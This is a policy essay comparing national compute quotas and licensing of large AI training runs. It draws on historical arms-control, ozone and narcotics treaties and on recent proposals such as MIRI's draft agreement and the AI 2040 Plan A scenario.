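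The leading companies also have a respectable argument for licences. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. A mandatory licence would bind every company at once, and unlike a quota it would not reduce the chips available for customers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June. The request may be sincere, but Anthropic should not write the tests, because it would probably find them easier to pass than a newcomer would.

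People mainly worried about catastrophe may prefer a few closely watched companies to hundreds of unwatched ones. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear in a jurisdiction, which is closer to a licence than to a quota. It earlier published a scenario in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation, but it now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. Domestic licences would give regulators practice and foreign governments something to inspect, though they would slow one country's companies before other countries had promised to slow theirs.

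### Military projects

Neither design would achieve much if armed forces could ignore it, and governments tend to exempt them. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would restrict how armed forces use their models, but not which models they train.

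The military would be easier to include under a quota than under licensing, because inspectors would only have to count its chips. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, set a precedent by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors would still learn the location and size of military data centres. A licence application would also have to describe the model, which the military may want to keep secret. Most governments would therefore demand a military exemption from licensing. Companies with defence contracts could then move their riskiest training into exempt projects.

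### The battleship quotas of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best historical test of quotas between rivals. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them unfinished, if the others made similar cuts. The treaty of February 1922 set these totals:

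| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, stopped their construction for ten years.

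Japan had wanted a fleet 70% as strong as America's, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its delegates would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting less, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its own waters. Washington could offer China a similar bargain today by relaxing export controls up to an agreed ceiling, but the Trump administration has been tightening them.

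The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 achieved its main purpose, which was to stop the battleship race. Governments scrapped dozens of ships, and the three largest navies broadly kept to their battleship totals while the limits lasted. The treaty worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, an advantage that a compute treaty would not have.

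Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number provided they stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Navies built up to those limits. Japan had twelve such cruisers by 1932, and several Japanese and Italian ones exceeded the permitted weight by more than a tenth. Japan also designed a small aircraft carrier, the Ryūjō, to weigh less than 10,000 tons, because the treaty did not count carriers below that size. Governments failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927. At London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the carrier limits to small carriers.

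Negotiators took eight years to catch up with shipbuilders who had adapted to the 1922 naval treaty. AI developers could adapt much faster, for example by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which requires new software but no construction. Negotiators may also limit the wrong thing. In 1922 most admirals thought that battleships would decide the next war. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and twenty years later carriers decided the major battles in the Pacific.

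Many Japanese officers considered the ratio insulting and too low for defence. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi after he accepted further limits at London. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the naval treaty. It demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, failed to get it, and walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the old maximum size.

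Japan's government was set on conquering China, so it would probably have fallen out with the United States even without the 5:3 naval ratio. In material terms the ratio was quite good for Japan, because American industry could have built far more than five ships for every three Japanese ones. Once the limits were gone, Congress voted in 1940 to enlarge the navy by about 70%. China could be in a similar position. A 2:1 compute ratio would be a big improvement on today's 7:1, but its leaders would have to sign a treaty that publicly ranked China at half the level of the United States.

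Still, the battleship limits lasted 14 years. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. By that standard, a compute quota could be worth having even if one side eventually abandoned it. But leaving would be much more dangerous than in the 1930s, because a country with plenty of chips could start a forbidden training run the day it left, whereas Japan needed four years to build the Yamato.

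### Changing the limits

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. An AI agreement could not wait that long. Algorithmic progress has recently cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. Over eight years, that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 1.7 million (6^8), although the trend is unlikely to last that long.

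A new licensing threshold would be easier to agree on than a new set of quotas. The same threshold applies to everyone, so governments could let a technical committee set it within limits they had agreed in advance. They could also write monthly reductions into the treaty and require a vote to stop them, so that the threshold would keep falling if the committee deadlocked. Efficient developers would complain, because each reduction would extend the rule to models they can train with little compute.

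With quotas, a committee could reduce every country's allowance by the same percentage without reopening the argument about shares. But it would also have to revise how it measures chips, which can alter the balance between countries. Suppose country A has twice country B's total peak speed, but B's chips move twice as much data in and out of memory for each unit of speed. The two countries would be equal if the committee measured memory bandwidth instead of peak speed. Experts on both sides would have strong technical reasons for their positions, with B's in favour of switching to bandwidth and A's against it.

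American ratification is another obstacle. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and an amendment normally needs them again. For a committee to change the numbers without another vote, the Senate would have to accept that power when it approved the original treaty. It would probably be more willing to let a committee change a threshold common to all countries than to let it change the American share of the world's chips.

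### Where the politics stands

None of the main international or White House initiatives of autumn 2026 has announced a national quota or a run licence. Amodei's September essay proposes a plan in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean stopping training runs. A quota or a licence could be used to limit the pace of progress, but the three steps specify neither.

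*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. For China, this amounts to an import quota of zero. Its foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Whatever their merits, export controls are a poor way to open negotiations with a rival that is also being asked to slow down.

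Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a more modest agreement between the two governments to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either country's chips or training runs.

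On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The one-page document has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules, although it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

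*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A government could enforce a speed limit by licensing large training runs or capping research compute, but the principles don't require either. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep the export controls while seeking coordination with China.

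Trump has little interest in quotas or licences. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would resist rules that control or stifle AI, though he accepted that its "bad elements" needed careful management. Even his June order on voluntary testing had upset some conservatives. Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) objected to giving a "deep-state bureaucracy" a role in AI. An American president who wanted mandatory licences would have to overcome that opposition before negotiating them with other countries.

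China sounds more willing, but its public position is vague. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen, he called for China and the United States to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. China risks little by calling for global rules while the United States refuses them. A better test of its position would be whether it would let foreign inspectors count Huawei's chips.

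The most recent proposal came on 30 November, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These checks could grow into a licensing system if developers had to pass them before training, but the announced outline doesn't include that. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations", so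 an early licensing body would have to rely on poor tests.

| Initiative in 2026 | National quota? | Run licence? | Nearest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | No, apart from the chip ban it seeks for China | No | Limits on the pace of progress |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | Talks that could prepare verification |
| White House accord | No | No | Outside evaluators |
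| Amodei's November principles | Not among the five | Not among the five | Speed limits, testing and auditing |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | No | No | Human involvement in decisions |
| Manchester Compact | Not in the announced outline | Not in the announced outline | Independent safety checks |

There is more support for preparing limits than for imposing them now. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still unsettled. Officials could begin with a chip registry,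 which both quotas and licences need, and negotiate shares and vetoes later.

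## Agreements that use both quotas and licences

Governments can use quotas and licences together. Two long-standing treaties, one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and one on narcotic drugs, set national totals and require permission for particular transactions. Several plans for AI combine controls on chips with controls on training, but most don't set a fixed total for each country.

### The ozone treaty

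The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each country has one limit on production and another on consumption, where

consumption = production + imports − exports.

A country that makes 1,000 tonnes, imports 200 and exports 500 therefore counts as having consumed 700, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Governments weight each tonne by the damage it does to ozone, much as analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one, and a tonne of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, counts as ten.

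Applied to chips, the same formula would measure how many a country adds in a year. It would also count the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers, which a cap on imports would miss. Taiwan could still make most of the world's AI chips, because it would subtract its exports. But the formula would leave out chips already installed, just as the protocol leaves out the CFCs in old refrigerators.

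The Montreal Protocol based its first cuts on each country's production and use of CFCs in 1986, so the biggest users got the biggest allowances. Developing countries that used little got ten extra years to comply, and later received money from a common fund. Unequal shares were easier to accept than they would be for compute, because the parties soon agreed to cut everyone's CFC allowance to zero, whereas a compute quota might leave China with half the American total indefinitely.

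The protocol is also fairly flexible. One country can transfer part of its production allowance to another, provided the two stay within their combined limits. A two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. The parties added import and export licences in 1997, after smugglers had built up a large trade in CFCs, so that officials could compare the exporter's records with the importer's.

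The agreement has worked well. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and the UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. Affordable substitutes helped a great deal, and AI chips have no comparable substitute.

The best-known breach involved CFC-11, which every country was supposed to have stopped making by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced around 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China. There were too few measuring stations to locate the rest. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

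Scientists found these factories by sampling the air, about six years after emissions began to rise. The quotas and licences had not exposed them. In six years, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10^26 operations.

### National estimates for narcotics

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which covers drugs such as morphine, cocaine and fentanyl, lets each government propose its own limit. Every year the government estimates how much of each drug its hospitals, laboratories and manufacturers will need. The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of thirteen independent experts, confirms the estimate or asks for changes. Under an amendment of 1972, the board can publish its own figure if it and the government disagree. It also sets estimates for countries that submit none. A government that runs short can ask for more during the year if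 it explains why.

Licences and permits control what happens within these totals. Manufacturers and traders need a licence, and every international shipment needs an import permit from the receiving government and an export permit from the sending one. Suppose a country has an estimate of 100 kg of morphine and has already bought 90 kg. If it orders another 20 kg, the exporting government should refuse at least 10 kg of the order. If a country makes or imports too much in one year and still has the excess at the end of that year, it must deduct the excess from the next year's total.

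This has worked well for legal trade. In the 1920s European drug companies supplied much of the illegal market, whereas the board now reports little or no diversion from legal international shipments. But the system has had much less effect on producers outside it. The UN estimates that Afghanistan alone grew enough poppies in 2022 to make about 6,200 tonnes of illegal opium.

The totals don't guarantee sensible use inside a country either. American doctors wrote about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, during an epidemic of addiction. The national estimates did little to restrain them because those estimates were largely based on what doctors prescribed. In many poorer countries, by contrast, estimates are so low and permits so cumbersome that patients in severe pain get no morphine.

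An AI agreement could copy this procedure, so that governments would not have to agree on a formula for dividing the world's compute. Each government would state how much compute it needed, and a board would confirm the amount. The narcotics board can compare a country's request with its population, hospitals and cancer rate, but no such standard exists for how much frontier training a country needs. A government that feared losing a race would presumably ask for as much as its rival had.

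### Why permits for shipments would not be enough

Morphine is consumed when it is used, so a permit for a shipment covers nearly everything that can happen to it. A chip may work for five years. In that time, a shipment of 10,000 H100s could perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for six training runs of 10^26 operations each, and the import permit would control none of them. A compute agreement therefore needs some control over how chips are used as well as how they are traded.

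Misuse of compute is also harder to notice. Released CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere, and illegal drugs lead to arrests, seizures and overdoses, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

Units of compute are also less stable, because better algorithms keep changing what a given number of operations can produce. The treaty would therefore have to revise its unit of account as well as its limits. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators could set the weighting for CFC-11 once, because a tonne of it does as much damage today as it did in 1987.

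### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for combining these controls in one agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which it thinks could take decades.

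Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval before starting and would have to let inspectors examine all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing, wherever the run took place. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run, and if it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause that run or every run of the same kind. Runs below 10^22, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week, would need no permission.

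The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and the parameters of many of them are public. Governments can't take those copies back, but they can limit how much developers improve the models. The limit applies to each run, and the article has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could try to stay under it by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Inspectors would have to prevent this by refusing approval, which they could do only for runs above 10^22 operations.

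Under Article III, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than amending a treaty, but either country could restore the old, looser threshold by refusing to approve the change.

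The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same thresholds but a less exclusive governing body. Its council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. A run may also go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Because MIRI's version requires two signatures before any run can start, an overworked agency would tend to delay runs under that version but let them through under the website's.

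The remaining articles deal mainly with chips and research. Within 120 days, governments would have to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide chips by reporting them as scrapped.

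| Article | Main provision | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval from 10^22, separate limit for post-training | Runs |
| V | Larger clusters only at declared sites | Where chips may be, but not how many |
| VI | Tracking of new chips, with an optional limit on yearly production | Growth of the world's stock |
| VII | Inspectors on site, and chips switched off if nobody can establish their use | Use of chips |
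| VIII | Bans or controls on research into better training methods and chips | Algorithmic progress and hardware |

The draft therefore contains licences and a ceiling on runs, but no national quota. The closest thing to a quota is the optional production limit in Article VI, which would allow manufacturers to replace old chips and expand modestly. If chips last five years, replacing a stock of 20 million would take 4 million a year. The article doesn't divide this production among countries, so the Americans could keep buying most of it. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but the whole council would have to consent to sales of chip-making equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

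### Objections to the draft

The ban on research is probably the most controversial part. MIRI agrees that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on operations can't last without one. It uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, which would eventually make dangerous training possible on home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the operations needed by as much as several years of ordinary progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced them by a factor of 7.2. It expects the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, and would exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

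That argument is sound but incomplete, because a data centre is much easier to monitor than a researcher's thoughts. MIRI would rely on interviews, intelligence, whistleblowers and checks on former AI researchers' jobs. These methods might work on a large laboratory that openly improves language models. A few mathematicians working on a related problem would be far harder to police, and even they might not know whether their work counted as AI research.

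Critics can also object that the draft leaves the chips in place. If the United States withdrew with 14.4 million H100-equivalents, it could in principle complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five hours. MIRI estimates that destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen that time to a decade or more. It prefers to keep the chips because people could keep benefiting from existing models, and it trusts inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter a withdrawal. The optional production limit would slow the growth of this danger but would not remove existing chips.

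Another objection is that chip tracking, code inspection and surveillance of researchers could help an authoritarian government. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers but considers the alternative worse, since a race might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military sites, and MIRI concedes that this could make the agreement look unfair.

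A more serious problem is that the draft allows people to keep running existing models, on the assumption that these can't do much to advance AI research themselves. That was plausible in August 2025, but METR has since attributed most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. MIRI anticipated this problem, writing that once models can do much to advance AI research, governments must control inference as well as training, and the controls become more invasive. An agreement signed now would therefore need rules about what existing models may do, which Article IV doesn't contain.

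MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the whole text soon. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stronger controls as political support grows.

### Chips only for countries that license

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) connects chips and licences differently, through a proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose regulation of frontier AI failed an international audit. A new agency would write the standards and check that countries meet them. The proposal is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards apply to the material.

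A country could become eligible by requiring developers to report large runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and submit to tests. Approval of individual runs might come later. Exporters would meanwhile register the chips and audit samples of them. Belfield proposes eventually adding features to the chips, such as one that stops them working without regular permission.

The agreement sets no national total, so a country with a certified regulator could buy as many chips as it could afford. This avoids the argument over shares. It also gives countries a strong reason to regulate, because most of them have no other source of advanced chips. Belfield notes that the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three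 companies.

Cutting off chip supplies would work fairly quickly against a country that wanted to stay competitive, because its chips would soon be out of date. It would do less to prevent the training of a particular dangerous model, because a country whose regulator failed an audit would still have the chips it had already bought.

Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks: the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, create a hierarchy of countries that some would resent, and increase tension with China. Belfield replies partly that American export controls already do these things, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. Belfield also thought in 2024 that smuggling was minor and that an independent Chinese chip supply was years or decades away. The view on smuggling now looks too optimistic, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled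 chips make up about a third of China's compute. Huawei's 6% share of the world's AI chips in 2025 is weaker evidence against the view on Chinese supply, but it means China could survive outside the agreement more easily than Malaysia could.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends, in the form of a story, that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, summarises the chip controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and nearly all chips would go to data centres that both countries could audit. Companies could keep training and selling models below a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising it for some years at about the level of the best human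 experts, and use those models to work on alignment.

The plan estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, it would have 30,000, enough for nearly four runs of 10^26 operations a year. The plan calculates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, which is one reason it doesn't extend the delay indefinitely.

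The plan restrains capabilities much more than compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. By 2040 the United States would have 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. These shares are far more equal than today's, although they come from growth under the deal and not from dividing a fixed total. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a limit on the pace of growth, in which governments auction permits for new compute and robots and use the money to pay citizens a dividend.

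Forethought objects that all this compute would make a breakdown much more dangerous. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times as fast. By that estimate, a 100-fold increase in compute by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

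Plan A would deter violations through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China would each put their data centres within the other's reach, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the offender's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since its own data centres would then be destroyed in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each country would also keep some chips in storage, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. After the destruction, the United States would therefore have ten times as much compute as China, instead of less than twice as much.

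Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting algorithms improve slowly. This is closer to a compute quota. Governments could relax it later by building more data centres, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy valuable ones to change course. The main drawback is that progress would come from algorithms, which hidden projects could copy. This approach might also produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario favours a similar variant and guesses that restricting chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

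*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the licensing side of Plan A has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree. A member of the team replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited others to propose something more structured. That reply is reasonable for a scenario, but a government would want to know the voting rules before putting its data centres within a rival's reach.

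### A national allowance for licensed runs

None of these plans combines the designs in the way the narcotics convention does, with permits that draw on a national total. It is possible to sketch an agreement that would. Each country gets a yearly allowance of training operations. A developer needs a licence for any run above a threshold, and the regulator deducts the run from the allowance:

remaining allowance = yearly allowance − sum of (operations in each licensed run × efficiency factor).

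The efficiency factor starts at 1 and rises for runs that use better algorithms. The figures below are invented to show how the rules interact.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| A licence is necessary above | 10^25 operations |
| Largest run a regulator may license | 2 × 10^26 |
| American allowance | 10^27 a year |
| Chinese allowance | 5 × 10^26 a year |
| Allowance of each of forty smaller countries | 5 × 10^25 a year |
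| Unused allowance | Expires at the end of the year |

To prevent splitting, the regulator would add up all the stages of a model's training, including post-training. The United States could license five runs of the maximum size, ten of 10^26 operations or about a hundred just above the threshold. Ordinary inference wouldn't count, so hospitals and banks could use as much of it as they liked. The quota would limit the number of large runs, which a licence alone wouldn't do, and the cap on each run's size would stop a country from putting its whole total into one enormous model.

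A drawback is that inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips, because the American allowance is less than 0.6% of the computation American chips could perform in a year. A 5% error in metering those chips would be nine times the allowance, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, as they would under licensing. The allowance would also do little to slow research overall, since most experiments are below the threshold.

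Suppose an American state laboratory wants to train a military model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The run would use a fifth of the national allowance, and companies that wanted the same operations would have reason to complain. Other governments would learn the size of the run without necessarily learning what the model was for. But the American regulator would be judging its own government's project. Negotiators could require a second signature from a foreign inspector, as in MIRI's draft, or let the laboratory withhold the details in exchange for a smaller maximum on such runs. The allowance would not limit a run that the laboratory didn't declare.

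A small company would have more trouble with its competitors than with the treaty, because larger companies could use up the American allowance. Suppose the small company needs 3 × 10^25 operations, or 3% of the allowance. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each licensed one run of the maximum size in January, nothing would be left. An auction would probably have the same result, because the largest companies could pay the most. The government could reserve a tenth of the allowance for newcomers, enough for three runs of 3 × 10^25 operations, and make companies return any operations they hadn't used by a certain date. A company that stayed below 10^25 operations would need neither a licence nor a share of the allowance.

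Countries with no frontier developers would have allowances to sell. Sales could make large runs more common, but they couldn't make the largest run any larger, as they could under a quota on chips, because each run has a maximum size. The forty smaller countries have 2 × 10^27 operations between them. If American companies bought them all, the United States could license fifteen of the largest runs instead of five. Kyoto's surplus allowances created the same problem, and a limit on purchases would contain it. If a country could buy no more than 20% of its own allowance, the United States would get one extra run. The treaty should also count each run against the allowance of the developer's home country and require that country's licence. Otherwise an American company could avoid a strict regulator by training in Brazil on Brazil's allowance.

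A sudden algorithmic advance is the hardest case. Suppose a company finds a method as important as the transformer, which makes each operation as effective as 7.2 operations were before. Without an adjustment, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would achieve what previously took 1.4 × 10^27. A technical body could suspend licences for runs that use the method, as the emergency powers in MIRI's draft would allow, and then set the efficiency factor for those runs at 7.2. The largest permitted run with the new method would then be about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, and developers would need a licence for runs of 1.4 × 10^24 or more.

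The company would object that 7.2 was too high, and it might be right, because the saving could differ between small and large runs. Its next discovery would not let it build more capable models in licensed runs, so it would have less reason to look for one and more reason to hide any it made. Inspectors who could read the training code might still notice a hidden discovery, but they would be much less likely to detect a group that had stolen the method and trained in secret. Such a group would need only about 110 H100s running for a year to reach the new licensing threshold.
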